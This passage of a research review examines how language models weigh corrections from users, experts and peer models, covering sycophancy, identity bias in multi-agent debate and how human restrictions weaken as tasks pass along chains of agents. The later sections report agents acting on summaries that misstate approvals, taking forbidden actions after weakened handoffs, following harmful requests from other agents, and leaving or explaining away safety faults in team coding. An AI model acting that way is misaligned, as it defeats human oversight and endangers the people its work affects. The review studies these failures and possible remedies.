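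This fits the evidence from activations better than the two papers' titles suggest. Both sets of experiments suggest a partly shared process for accepting a claim, plus something that depends on who makes it. The practical difference is in what a developer can change. Kumar and Chopra reduced Qwen3.5's acceptance of false claims from a source from 42.7% to 5.2%, but they didn't test whether the model could still learn from true ones, and the results from the weights give reason to doubt that it could.

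### Whether status makes revision more accurate

Following a more reliable source is useful only if it leads to better answers. *When Expert Disagreement Hurts*, from November 2026, measures separately how an adviser's status affects how often models change their answers and how accurate they are. The researchers gave five models 1,989 yes/no questions from medicine, science and law, each with an excerpt meant to settle the answer. Another assistant then disagreed without giving a reason. The prompt either left this assistant anonymous or described it as specialised in the subject, so the "expert" was an AI system rather than a person.

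| Model | Effect of the expert label on answers changed | Effect of the expert label on accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | +6.9 points | −5.2 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +5.2 points | −3.8 points |
| Mistral 7B | +5.0 points | −0.9 points (could be chance) |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +2.6 points | +0.3 points (could be chance) |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −1.9 points | +2.4 points |

Higher status usually made the models revise their answers more often, but it didn't reliably make the revisions more accurate. Llama and Mistral changed about the same number of extra answers, but only Llama clearly lost accuracy. Claude's results also varied by subject, which its average doesn't show. Without the legal questions, the expert label made Claude change fewer answers and improved its accuracy by 3.5 points.

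All five models were less accurate after an expert disagreed with their first answers, by between 1.9 and 16.1 points. They changed wrong answers more readily than right ones, but not by enough to prevent a net loss. In a version where the expert gave an argument, GPT-4o mini corrected 70.0% of its errors and abandoned 27.7% of its right answers. Since 91.8% of its answers were right at first, its accuracy fell by 19.7 points. Of four newer models tested on a smaller set of questions, only Claude Opus 4.8 avoided a loss, mainly because it hardly ever changed its answer.

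Stated reliability did affect the models' answers. Claude Sonnet 4 changed 1.4% of its answers, down from 7.8%, when "but they may be wrong" was added to the description of the expert. Telling models to revise only if the excerpt supported the change reduced the number of right answers abandoned after a bare disagreement from 171 to 76 across three models. The instruction helped less when the disagreement came with an argument, presumably because a plausible argument can make the excerpt seem to support the wrong answer.

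### When deference to a user is rational

Users often know things that a model doesn't, such as what their code did when they ran it or what they meant by an ambiguous question. An objection is also informative in itself, because people are more likely to object when something is wrong. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time, and its users object to 40% of its wrong answers and 5% of its right ones. After an objection, the probability that the answer was right is:

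(0.90 × 0.05) / (0.90 × 0.05 + 0.10 × 0.40) = 0.53

When a user objects to a model's answer, the model should seriously reconsider it, even if the user gives no reason. In most experiments, however, the researchers decide when the user objects, and they often choose only questions the model got right. A policy that works well with real users could therefore look sycophantic in such a test.

Several of the results support this defence. Models gave more weight to sources when there was reason to believe they were accurate, and usually sided with a professor over the user. Even the user's advantage over a friend might be reasonable, because users endorse an answer when they say "I think it's C" but only report one when they say "a friend thought it was C".

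It is harder to tell whether models give users the right amount of weight. In Llama 3.1 8B, a user's unsupported wrong suggestion raised the log-odds of that answer by 5.59. On a question with four options, a shift that large is justified only if the user is right about 99% of the time. But Llama's probabilities may be too extreme, as Gemma's were in the latitude experiment. It is fairer to compare the user with the reliable sources in Llama's experiment, whose wrong suggestions raised the log-odds by 6.49. If we assume those sources were right 90% of the time and rescale Llama's probabilities to match, the user's suggestion gets the weight due to someone who is right about 85% of the time. That may be reasonable for school science questions, which many adults can answer, but it would be far too much for specialist ones.

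Some of the other results are hard to justify on grounds of accuracy. A model that judged an argument by its merits would give it similar weight whether it appeared in a user's message or in a side-by-side comparison. A user who sends an argument may also be vouching for it, but the models treated that support as better evidence than it was. In Kim and Khashabi's experiment, the extra deference in conversation changed more right answers to wrong than wrong to right, in percentage terms. The large effect of "The answer should be C" is also hard to justify as a response to evidence and makes more sense as obedience.

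A user's persistence can be poor evidence too, because the model may have caused it. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, asked 557 people to work out the rule behind the sequence 2, 4, 6 with help from a chatbot. The rule was that all the numbers were even. Only 5.9% of those using the ordinary GPT-5.1 chatbot found it, compared with 29.5% of those who received random sequences that followed the rule. The chatbot tended to reinforce first guesses, which made people more confident but brought them no closer to the truth. If a model treats such a user's later insistence as new evidence, it is partly counting its own earlier agreement.

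## How models combine answers from several peers

In multi-agent debate, several language models answer the same question, read one another's answers and revise their own. After a few rounds, a majority vote usually decides the group's answer. Every model acts as both judge and advisor, because the answer it gives in one round becomes advice to the others in the next. Researchers hope the models will catch one another's mistakes. The debaters are often copies of a single model, and their first answers differ only because the model picks its words with some randomness.

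The standard prompt labels each debater's previous answer as its own. In *When Identity Skews Debate*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) used a version that shows the question, then the debater's last reply under the words "This was your most recent opinion", then the other agents' replies. It ends with an instruction to consider the other agents' opinions and answer again. Choi and colleagues wanted to know whether these labels change how much weight a reply gets.

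### Separate weights for oneself and for a peer

Their mathematical model describes a debater's belief as one positive number for each possible answer. The debater's chance of giving an answer is that answer's number divided by the total. If the numbers for A, B and C are 5, 3 and 2, the debater answers A half the time.

Each reply the debater reads then adds to the number for the answer it supports. The debater's own reply adds one weight, w_self, and a peer's reply adds another, w_peer:

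new belief in an answer = old belief + w_self (if the debater gave it) + w_peer (for each peer that gave it)

Suppose the debater answered A and its only peer answered B, with w_self = 1 and w_peer = 4. The numbers become 6, 7 and 2, which total 15. In the next round, the debater switches to B with probability 7/15, or 0.47, and repeats A with probability 6/15, or 0.40. Choi and colleagues call the first probability conformity and the second obstinacy. The gap between them has two parts:

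conformity − obstinacy = [(old belief in peer's answer − old belief in own answer) + (w_peer − w_self)] / new total

In the example, the belief part is (3 − 5)/15 = −0.13 and the identity part is (4 − 1)/15 = 0.20, so the gap is 0.07. The debater found A more plausible, but the extra weight on the peer's reply was larger than that difference in plausibility.

Without names, the debater has no basis for using different weights. If the two replies still add 5 in total, each adds 2.5, the numbers become 7.5, 5.5 and 2, and the gap is −0.13. The Identity Bias Coefficient is the difference that the names make:

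coefficient = gap with names − gap without names = (w_peer − w_self) / new total

The coefficient in this example is 0.20. The names favour the peer when the coefficient is positive and the debater's own answer when it is negative. The second equals sign holds only if removing the names leaves the total added weight unchanged. If each nameless reply added 1, the coefficient would be 0.23.

### Do debaters lean toward the peer?

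Choi and colleagues ran debates among five copies of the same model, each of which read one peer's reply. They used hard science questions (GPQA), the professional medicine questions from the MMLU benchmark, a sentence-completion test (HellaSwag) and school maths problems (GSM8K). The coefficients after one round were:

| Model | GPQA | MMLU medicine | HellaSwag | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.098 | 0.307 | 0.252 | 0.080 |
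| Mistral 7B | 0.087 | −0.015 | 0.100 | −0.145 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.331 | 0.408 | 0.539 | 0.220 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.262 | 0.584 | 0.311 | 0.092 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.076 | 0.200 | 0.249 | 0.079 |

In 18 of the 20 combinations, including names shifted the model towards the peer's answer. The effect was largest for Qwen2.5 32B on the medicine questions. When it disagreed with a named peer, it adopted the peer's answer 80.0% of the time and kept its own 19.2% of the time, a gap of 60.8 percentage points. Without names, the rates were 51.2% and 48.8%, a gap of 2.4 points.

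That fall to nearly zero follows from the design. The nameless prompt also shuffles the replies, so a debater can't tell which of two replies, both written by copies of the same model, is its own. It can't favour either, and the expected gap is zero however well or badly it judges the arguments. The result therefore doesn't show that debaters reason better without names, but the range of the nameless gaps, from −0.157 to 0.111, gives an idea of the random error. Seven of the 18 positive coefficients are 0.10 or smaller and could easily be noise, but the other eleven are at least 0.20.

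Besides adding names, the named prompt, unlike the nameless one, always puts the peer's reply last and asks the debater to consider "these agents' opinions", which most naturally means the peers' opinions. Some of the lean toward peers may come from the order or from following that instruction.

Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026), in *Who Convinced Whom?*, measured the effects of a text's label and its position separately. They swapped the text labelled as a debater's own with the text labelled as a peer's, and placed the debater's own text either before or after the peers' replies. Labelling a text as the debater's own raised the log-odds of that text's answer against the rival answer by 0.75 in Qwen3.5 9B, 1.09 in Llama 3.1 8B and 1.30 in Gemma 4 E4B, which multiplies the odds by between 2.1 and 3.7. Moving the text changed the log-odds by no more than 0.03.

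Position hardly mattered in these three models, but the label increased the weight on the debater's own answer, as in the latitude experiment. Choi and colleagues found the opposite effect, including in Llama 3.1 8B, which appears in both studies. Batra and colleagues read the probabilities before the debater had written any reasoning, while Choi and colleagues counted answers given after step-by-step reasoning. This difference can't explain everything, because in 52.4% of the cases where Llama changed its answer after reading its peers, it could already give the new answer before reasoning. The instruction about "these agents' opinions" and the number of peers could also matter. Until someone runs both measurements on the same prompts, it is unclear which way identity labels push a debater in general.

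The weighted update is also too simple because it gives a peer's reply the same weight whether its argument is good or bad. Batra and colleagues found that peers' reasoning without the final answer line raised Qwen3.5 9B's log-odds for the peers' answer by 1.31, while the answer line alone raised them by 0.59. The reasoning often reveals the answer, so the comparison doesn't fully separate the two, but the argument clearly has some effect beyond the answer itself.

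With several peers, the number of replies on each side matters as well as the names attached to them. If every reply has a weight of 1 and four peers disagree with the debater, they add 4 to their answer and the debater adds only 1 to its own. Removing names doesn't change that imbalance. Choi and colleagues write that identity bias can compound as the number of peers grows, but in their own test with Qwen2.5 7B, the bias coefficient was lower with four disagreeing peers than with one on every benchmark, though it increased from the first round of debate to the second.

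### Why better revisions may not raise accuracy

Removing names seemed to reduce debaters' harmful changes of answer more than their helpful ones. On the medicine questions, Qwen2.5 32B debaters gave up a right answer for a peer's wrong one 64.3% less often, but gave up a wrong answer for a peer's right one only 14.9% less often. Yet when Choi and colleagues compared accuracy with and without names in three models, it barely changed in any of them.

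They argue that there was no reason to expect a gain. Suppose every copy of a model has a probability p of giving the right answer. On average, a share p of the weight that their replies add will go to the right answer, so:

expected new probability = (p × old total + p × added weight) / (old total + added weight) = p

The result holds however much weight each model gives itself and its peers. Debate among copies can change which of them are right, but it shouldn't change how many are right on average. The proof assumes that debaters can't tell good arguments from bad ones, though debate is supposed to rely on that ability. Qwen's revision rates fell unevenly, which suggests that it has some of that ability, so the proof can't fully explain why Qwen's accuracy stayed the same.

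Measured gains from debate are small. In Batra and colleagues' experiment, three copies of a model that debated for three rounds were more accurate than a simple vote on their first answers by 1.2 percentage points in Qwen and Gemma, and by 0.5 points in Llama, a difference that could be due to chance. Compared with a control in which each copy reconsidered alone for the same number of rounds, debate increased the share of questions on which all three copies agreed on a wrong answer by 3.1 to 7.4 percentage points. On questions where the copies initially disagreed, three debaters were equivalent to only 1.02 to 1.07 independent voters after twelve rounds, by the formula for correlated advisors, compared with 1.70 to 2.10 for copies working alone.

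Some of the improvement after a debate may come from the extra attempts rather than from the peers. *The Cost of Consensus* (2026) reports that the small model Ministral 3 8B solved 24.7% of hard maths problems on its first try, 48.3% after revising alone and 20.7% after debating. On hard general-knowledge questions, revising alone did at least as well as debate in all three models tested.

### Misleading peers and helpful peers

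The effects of right and wrong peers are hard to compare in a live debate because the peers' answers depend on the model and the question. Scripted peers make the comparison possible. In the June 2026 experiment by Qu and colleagues, compared with a split group, unanimous wrong peers raised the harmful revision rate from 15.6% to 62.9%, while unanimous right peers raised the beneficial revision rate from 32.7% to 51.5%. The split-group baseline exaggerates the difference between these increases, and the researchers caution that the two sets of questions also differ in difficulty.

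The four models behind these averages behaved very differently:

| Model | Harmful revision, split group → all wrong | Beneficial revision, split group → all right |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 4.1% → 95.5% | 55.6% → 98.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 17.8% → 79.6% | 44.0% → 59.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 51.7% → 61.3% | 24.4% → 39.9% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 10.5% → 18.4% | 3.2% → 5.0% |

Gemma seldom followed its peers, whether they were right or wrong. Mistral abandoned half its right answers even when the group was split, and right peers made more difference to it than wrong ones. The evidence that models are easier to mislead than to correct therefore comes mostly from Qwen and Llama.

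Harmful revision counts only answers that were right at first, so it misses the effect of wrong peers on answers that were already wrong. When all six peers agreed on a wrong answer, 56.8% of the answers that were already wrong changed to that answer. With the split group, only 20.7% changed to another wrong answer. Accuracy is the same whether a group's wrong answers are scattered or identical, but a majority vote can overrule scattered ones more easily.

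Asking the models to reason step by step reduced harmful revision from 63.9% to 36.5% when the peers all agreed on a wrong answer, but it also made the models less likely to accept right answers. Asking them to reconsider after seeing the peers' answers reduced harmful revision from 63.9% to 41.2% and beneficial revision from 52.7% to 33.4%, largely because the models went back to their first answers.

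### The trade-off between resistance and receptivity

In *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance–Receptivity Frontier* (August 2026), Hussain and Nielbo examined whether any remedy avoids this drawback. They tested 23 open-weight models with 14 to 70 billion parameters on questions from MMLU, GPQA and SimpleQA, a factual recall test without multiple-choice options. Each model first answered alone, then received a new prompt containing the question and answers from four scripted AI assistants, but not its own first answer.

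Resistance is the share of right answers that a model keeps when all the peers are wrong, or 100% minus the harmful revision rate. Receptivity is the share of wrong answers that it corrects when all the peers are right, or the beneficial revision rate. Without any remedy, average resistance was 74.9% on MMLU, 41.1% on GPQA and 17.8% on SimpleQA, and average receptivity was 59.6%, 70.0% and 94.3%, respectively. Models relied more on their peers when they were less able to check an answer themselves.

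The table shows how many percentage points each remedy added to resistance and to receptivity, in that order.

| Remedy | Change to the prompt | MMLU | GPQA | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Devil's Advocate | One peer gives a different wrong answer | +1.5 / −3.7 | −0.7 / −3.7 | +0.1 / −1.0 |
| Question Distillation | Focus on the question and ignore how peers framed their answers | +5.1 / −5.8 | +3.9 / −5.4 | +1.8 / −0.5 |
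| Empowered Persona | You are a confident, independent expert | +4.5 / −9.5 | +8.0 / −10.8 | +5.4 / −6.4 |
| Reflection | Reconsider the question on its own merits | +7.9 / −15.3 | +8.3 / −16.0 | +10.0 / −8.0 |
| Anchored Reconsideration | Change your answer only for a specific reason | +4.9 / −10.7 | +4.6 / −11.2 | +5.1 / −5.6 |
| Reasoning first | Work through the question step by step | +2.6 / +2.2 | +4.7 / −10.0 | +5.9 / −7.3 |

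When Hussain and Nielbo plotted resistance against receptivity, the first five remedies and the original prompt fell close to a single downward-sloping line on each dataset (R² between 0.80 and 0.90). Anchored Reconsideration, which they designed to improve both, fell on the line too. They attribute this to the model having only its own inclination and the peers' claim to work from. An instruction can change which of these the model favours, but it adds no information about which is right.

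Whether this trade is worth making depends on how often the peers are right. On MMLU, Reflection saves 7.9 of every 100 right answers when the peers are unanimously wrong, but loses 15.3 corrections for every 100 wrong answers when the peers are unanimously right. So it raises accuracy only if the first case occurs at least 1.9 times as often as the second. That seems unlikely in a group of competent models, though it could happen if someone had tampered with them.

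Having models reason first was the only remedy that raised both resistance and receptivity on any dataset, but across MMLU as a whole neither gain was distinguishable from chance. The gains were clear in the 20 subjects where a model can usually work out the answer, such as maths and physics. In these subjects, resistance rose from 70.7% to 77.9% and receptivity from 62.9% to 72.5%. Neither changed much in the 37 subjects that depend mainly on recall. Hussain and Nielbo divided the subjects this way after seeing the pattern across datasets, but a rater who knew only their written criterion classified 56 of the 57 the same way. Many GPQA questions also require reasoning, but the models answered only 36.9% correctly on their own, so their reasoning was probably often wrong.

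The rise in receptivity may come from reasoning itself rather than from the models learning more from their peers. The models gave their first answers without reasoning, and the experiment had no condition in which they reasoned without peers. Some of the extra corrections could be on questions that the models would have solved alone by reasoning.

The difference from Qu and colleagues' result is probably related to the model's earlier answer. In their experiment, the models reasoned before seeing the peers' answers, and that reasoning stayed in the conversation, whereas Hussain and Nielbo's models had no earlier argument. A model that can see its own argument for a wrong answer may well stick to that answer.

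How peers present their answers has a modest effect. On MMLU, the models abandoned 22.8% of their right answers when four wrong peers simply stated an answer. The rate was 18.6% when the peers said they were absolutely certain and 24.9% when they added a brief, generic reason. Replacing one of the four with a peer who gave the right answer lowered the rate to 15.3%. Devil's Advocate, in which the dissenter is also wrong, helped much less, so dissent seems to protect a model mainly when the dissenter is right.

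### What removing names costs when one peer is better

Copies of one model are equally reliable, so removing their names discards no useful information. The same is true of removing group labels unrelated to accuracy, such as the colours in Soffer and colleagues' experiment. But names can be useful when peers differ in ability.

Suppose a judge with no opinion of its own hears from three independent peers on a two-option question. One peer is right 90% of the time and the other two 60%. Bayes' rule gives the best peer's answer a weight of 2.20 in log-odds and each of the others' a weight of 0.41, so the judge should side with the best peer even when both of the others disagree, and will then be right 90% of the time. A judge that doesn't know which peer is which can only follow the majority, and will be right 79.2% of the time.

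Choi and colleagues looked for such a drawback by giving copies of Qwen2.5 7B different personas for the medicine questions. Removing the names reduced how often debaters adopted the doctor's answers from 52.2% to 34.8%, and a general assistant's from 64.3% to 42.9%, a drop of one third in both cases. But the two personas were about equally accurate, so hiding the names concealed no real difference in expertise.

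Pappu, El and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, studied teams of four different models, including some of the strongest from 2025. The models discussed each question for four rounds and then voted. In one condition, the prompt named the model with the most expertise on that question. The researchers had chosen this model by checking which ones answered the question correctly alone.

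| Benchmark (100 questions each) | Best single model | Team, expert not named | Team, expert named | At least one member right alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU Pro | 86.5% | 86% | 86% | 91.8% |
| GPQA Diamond | 78% | 76% | 83% | 88.8% |
| SimpleQA | 52% | 51% | 60% | 62.3% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (text only) | 29% | 28% | 36% | 47.5% |
| MATH-500 | 73.5% | 63% | 75% | 79.0% |

Naming the expert raised accuracy by 7 to 12 points on four of the five benchmarks. When the expert wasn't named, no team beat its best member. These gains are probably close to the largest that naming an expert could produce, because a real system can't know in advance which member will be right on each question.

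Even when told who the expert was, the teams scored 2.3 to 11.5 points lower than they could have by always adopting the expert's answer. (The abstract mentions losses of up to 41.1% "even when explicitly told who the expert is", but that figure comes from teams that weren't told.) Pappu and colleagues also studied discussions in which teams of older, smaller models ranked items by their usefulness for survival. Members often proposed a compromise between their own ranking and the expert's, and teams that compromised more tended to do worse. On a task about a crash on the moon, naming the expert didn't help. Compromising also had an advantage, since a member instructed to sabotage the ranking did little damage.

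*Peer Identity Bias in Multi-Agent LLM Evaluation* (2026) found that removing names from just one part of a system for evaluating texts could make identity appear not to matter, because opposite effects cancelled out. A developer who wants to know how names affect the results therefore has to remove them from every part of the system.

A system could instead replace each name with information about the peer's accuracy. Batra and colleagues found that models respond more to this information than to status. Changing a peer's stated record from poor to strong moved the log-odds toward that peer's answer by 0.56 to 1.91, depending on the model. Changing the peer from a member of the public to a professor moved them by 0.01 to 0.79. In all three models, a professor with a poor record had less influence than a peer with no description.

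*Remember and Reweight* (2026) proposes supplying these records automatically. Before a debater reads a peer's answer, the system looks up similar past debates, checks how often that peer was right in them and marks the answer as high-confidence if the record is good enough. In the paper's mathematical analysis, lower weights also slow the spread of a shared mistake. Three peers with the same misconception and a weight of 0.4 each would pull the group toward it about as fast as 1.2 peers with full weight.

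The marks of trust would have to be accurate, because models don't reliably check whether a trusted peer is right in a given case. When Qu and colleagues increased the number of peers with titles such as "team leader" from one to five, models switched to those peers' answer about 30 percentage points more often when it was right and 28 points more often when it was wrong.

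## What unequal weighting does to systems built from several models

In a debate, every model can read the others' answers. Many working systems instead pass a task along a chain of agents, which are language models that can take actions such as sending email or editing files. Each agent sees mainly what the previous one wrote. A small difference in how agents treat two sources can grow as the task moves down the chain.

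### One correction, four agents

Take an invented company with four agents. The first summarises incoming messages, the second writes a plan, the third carries it out and the fourth reviews the result. The head of security writes, "Don't send the vendor report until I've approved it." On the same day, another AI system sends a note about a different problem with the report. Suppose each agent preserves the human's note with probability 0.8 and the AI's with probability 0.9. The chances that the notes survive all four agents are:

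human note: 0.8⁴ = 0.41

AI note: 0.9⁴ = 0.66

At each step, the AI's note is 1.125 times as likely to survive as the human's. That ratio compounds to 1.6 after four steps and would reach 2.6 after eight. No published experiment seems to have measured the real rates. The calculation also treats each agent's handling of a note as independent of the others', but a clearly worded note would probably be more likely to survive at every step.

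The note's apparent source may also change along the way. The planner reads the summariser's text, not the original email, so the human's note may reach it as a message from another AI. If the note then survives at the AI rate, its overall chance is 0.8 × 0.9³ = 0.58, higher than if it were still attributed to the human. If the agents favoured humans instead, with the two probabilities reversed, losing that attribution would cut the note's chance from 0.66 to 0.46. In either case, the agent that acts may no longer be able to identify whose approval to wait for.

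### How a requirement becomes a remark

A warning can be passed from one model to another and still fail to prevent the action it rules out. In *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran 1,296 trials with six model configurations. In each trial, a reviewing agent correctly identified a reason to rule out an action, such as a missing approval. A second agent wrote a handoff, and a third chose what to do without seeing the full policy. When the handoff stated the restriction in full, no agent broke it. In one weakened version, the handoff described the missing approval as a formality to complete later, and the third agent asked to send the document anyway.

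Handoffs that left the question of approval to a later agent led to forbidden actions in 60.8% of trials. Compressing the restriction through several simulated steps weakened it in 97.2% of handoffs but led to forbidden actions in only 31.9%. An agent can therefore act safely on a note with a weakened restriction and still pass that weakened restriction to the next agent.

Sun and colleagues designed each kind of handoff in advance, so these rates are a poor estimate of how often agents weaken a restriction in ordinary work. They also set up the acting agent so that it wouldn't stop for a caveat alone. The restrictions weren't labeled as coming from a human or an AI, so the experiment can't show whether a person's restrictions would weaken faster than an AI's.

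Two other experiments suggest what makes handoffs worse. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025) found that messages passed along a line of agents lost their meaning faster when the prompt didn't tell the agents to be accurate. In *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026), all six models lost knowledge when each agent left only its own short note for the next. Most of the loss disappeared when the agent writing the note could read the full record.

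### How the source disappears

An agent that works for a long time eventually fills its context, the amount of text it can take in at once, and then typically writes a summary and continues from that. *When Memory Becomes Authority* (2026) reports that stored memories commonly keep a claim but give it more authority than its source had, and that such memories can lead agents to take unauthorised actions.

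Chu (2026), in *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?*, examined summaries written by two small open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b. The tasks were artificial but came with a complete record of who had approved what. Chu traced 42 summaries that wrongly described an action as approved. In 18 of them, someone had given approval and then withdrawn it, and in 21 the summary relied on a comment by someone with no power to approve.

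In one case, Ben Mehta approved renaming a file at step 1 and withdrew the approval at step 3. The summary said that Mehta had approved it on one condition and left out the withdrawal, which was a human correction. The next agent went ahead with the renaming in two of four runs, and in none after Chu replaced the summary's sentence about the approval with neutral filler.

Such errors were rare. Two AI readers confirmed a false approval in 0.1% of one model's summaries and 1.3% of the other's, though they read only the summaries that a program had flagged. But replacing the sentences that contained false approvals cut unauthorised actions from 24 to 7 out of 120 runs in one analysis, and from 17 to 11 out of 48 in a later one.

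### Echoes and outvoting

When several agents restate one AI's claim, it can look as if several sources agree. *LaunderBench* (Jiao, Liao and Sun, 2026) tested whether twelve models notice such repetition, using web pages about invented facts. In 100 pairs of page sets, the two sets differed only in which pages cited which, so that a claim had one origin in one set and two independent origins in the other.

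GPT-5.5 called the claim established in 4 cases when the pages shared an origin and in 93 when their origins were independent. Claude Opus 4.8 did so in 0 and 50 cases, respectively, and GPT-4o in 100 and 100. Only three of the twelve models distinguished strongly between the two conditions. The pages were search results, not messages between agents, but an agent that repeats another's note also creates several sources with one origin. If three agents pass on one AI's note and a fourth passes on the human's, a model like GPT-4o might well treat them as three independent sources against one.

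When only one member of a team receives a correction, the team may also fail to adopt it after discussion. Pappu and colleagues tested teams built from Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini. Teams of eight fell further behind their best-informed member than teams of two or four did, even when the prompt named that member.

In one of their tasks, the facts that all the agents shared pointed to the wrong candidate for student president, and only one agent had the facts that pointed to the right one. The team's ranking had 98.7% more error than that agent's. Telling the team which agent was informed reduced the excess to 73.5%, but this difference could be due to chance. On this task and one other, teams also did worse when the informed agent conceded to the others. The effect of a human correction may therefore depend on how firmly the agent relaying it sticks to it.

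### Rank among agents

Agents in a system often have ranks, such as manager and worker, which may affect how much weight their messages get. In *Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?*, Vijjini, Manjunath and Chaturvedi (2026) cast six models in 14 pairs of roles, such as principal and teacher or head chef and sous chef. One agent tried to change the other's mind, for example about whether nuclear power is safe. GPT-5 judged whether the attempt had succeeded, and human annotators agreed with its judgments about 80% of the time.

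Superiors succeeded in 18.2% to 30.9% of conversations, depending on the model, and subordinates in 15.7% to 25.0%. Superiors did better in all six models, by margins ranging from 1.6 points in Llama 3.1 70B to 6.4 in a Phi model. The gap was generally smaller in larger models. Science News' *AI may respond differently to bosses and subordinates* introduced the results in July with the line that AI agents "seem to obey authority", which is a strong claim for gaps this small.

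It is also unclear whether the listener's deference caused the gap. Language models wrote both sides of each conversation in character after two opening turns from an existing dataset, so an agent playing a principal may have argued more forcefully than one playing a teacher. Giving both roles the same script would settle this. Most topics were matters of opinion, so the results can't show whether rank led agents to worse answers.

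Telling GPT-5 not to favour rank nearly closed the gap between superiors and subordinates, but only by making the model very hard for either to persuade. Superiors' success rate fell from 18.2% to 1.8%, and subordinates' fell from 15.7% to 1.6%. Prompts in debate have a similar trade-off, since those that protect models from peers who are wrong usually also make them less open to correct peers.

Models have also carried out harmful requests from other agents, as Vijjini and colleagues found.

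### Problems that nobody takes up

A correction can fail even if every agent believes it, because each may leave another to act on it. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Aligning AI Teams* by giving the same job to a single agent and to a team of nine. In each team, a project manager divided the work among eight coders, who could not message one another. The researchers repeated the experiment with five Claude models.

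One job was to write a program that decides which of 100 intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. No program could meet both goals, because treating even 27 patients at $4,000 each and discharging the rest at $500 each costs $1,445 on average, so the agents had to decide which goal mattered more.

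The teams' programs caught fewer cases than the single agents' programs did. The gap was 59 percentage points with Mythos Preview, 36 with Opus 4.7 and 35 with Opus 4.6, but only about 5 with Opus 4.1 and 1 with Sonnet 4.6. On a second job, a news recommender that was supposed to avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five, at 3 points. A model's behaviour in one team therefore doesn't reliably predict its behaviour in another.

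Much of the sepsis gap seems to come from diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of group members to leave a problem to someone else. Teams were less likely than single agents to test the finished program on real data, to notice that it missed patients and to try to fix it. Some agents that noticed the problem passed it to another agent, explained it away or ignored it. After accounting for testing, noticing and fixing, the single agents' average advantage fell from 24.1 points to 3.9.

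That analysis shows an association but can't prove the cause. The behaviour was also labelled by a Claude model that knew how each run had turned out, although it had to quote evidence. On the news recommender, the same behaviours consistently explained part of the gap only for Opus 4.7.

The most reliable remedy was for the manager to make one coder the safety lead, with the power to change any file, and to write a safety document for all the coders. On the sepsis job, the lead alone raised the share of cases caught by 26.4 percentage points over the ordinary team, the document alone by 15.2 and both together by 31.8. Peer review did not reliably help, even when reviewers had instructions to look for safety problems, and neither did making every coder responsible for safety or telling coders to report concerns to the manager. A group chat helped some models, but its average gain of 12.5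 points could be due to chance.

None of the teams received a correction from a person. But if coders ignore a fault because it is outside their task, they may also ignore a human's note about another coder's file.

### Advisors trained for one model

The effect of a correction also depends on whether the agent receiving it needed the advice. In *ADVISD*, Agrawal, Cui and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, to advise a much stronger model, the executor, before each step of a task. They did not train the executor, which was either Gemini 3.7 Flash or Claude Sonnet 4.6. A heading above the advice described it as optional.

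An executor might search for flights well but guess the passenger's ID number when booking. Advice to look up the number could fix the booking, while more detailed advice about searching would be correct but change nothing. Agrawal and colleagues say that plausible corrections can leave an executor's behaviour unchanged, but they don't measure how often this happens.

They do estimate how much each piece of advice mattered, by comparing the probability of the executor's actual response with and without the advice:

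influence = average over tokens of (log-probability with advice − log-probability without advice)

The executors' providers don't reveal the executors' probabilities, so the small advisor calculates both, and the result is a prediction about the executor rather than a measurement. During training, another model reviewed failed attempts and proposed better advice. The advisor learned from a proposal only if the advisor's original advice had a large estimated influence, in either direction, or if the advisor had wrongly stayed silent.

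| Advisor | Tasks completed by Gemini 3.7 Flash | Tasks completed by Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8% | 54.9% |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 56.1% | 54.2% |
| The executor's own model | 59.2% | 60.4% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained on task results only | 61.4% | 58.9% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained on results and all proposals | 62.7% | 59.7% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained on results and selected proposals | 67.8% | 63.1% |

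The untrained advisor lowered both scores slightly, so an executor that ignored it would have lost nothing. Learning from a random selection of proposals did about as well as learning from all of them, which suggests that the gain came from choosing the right proposals. In the one training run the researchers describe in detail, the advisor also learned to stay silent more often, at 23.8% of steps early on and 43.5% later.

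A developer can train an AI advisor on thousands of attempts until its advice works on a particular executor, while a person who steps in once has had no such practice. AI corrections might therefore change an executor's behaviour more than human corrections do, even if the executor gives equal weight to advice labelled as human and advice labelled as AI. The experiment had no human advisors, so this remains a guess.

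### Design choices

Developers have at least five ways to change how corrections pass from one model to the next. Researchers have tested a version of each, but not for human and AI corrections passing through a full chain of models.

| Design choice | Closest test | Still only a proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Remove source labels | Debates without names | Removing labels from human and AI corrections in a chain |
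| Keep source labels | One handoff (Jiao and colleagues); stored memories (*When Memory Becomes Authority*) | Keeping a human or AI label intact through every step |
| Attach accuracy records | Stated records of peers in debates | Records that follow a correction from agent to agent |
| Require a check before adoption | Permission checks before acting (Sun and colleagues) | The same check for human and AI corrections |
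| Send corrections to every agent | A safety document for all coders (Srinivasan and colleagues) | Sending a person's correction to every agent during the work |

Removing labels prevents agents from favouring a source by name, but it also hides who can answer questions about a correction or withdraw it. In debates among copies of one model, removing names barely changed accuracy. That result may not apply to advice from a person and an AI system, because the two may not be equally reliable.

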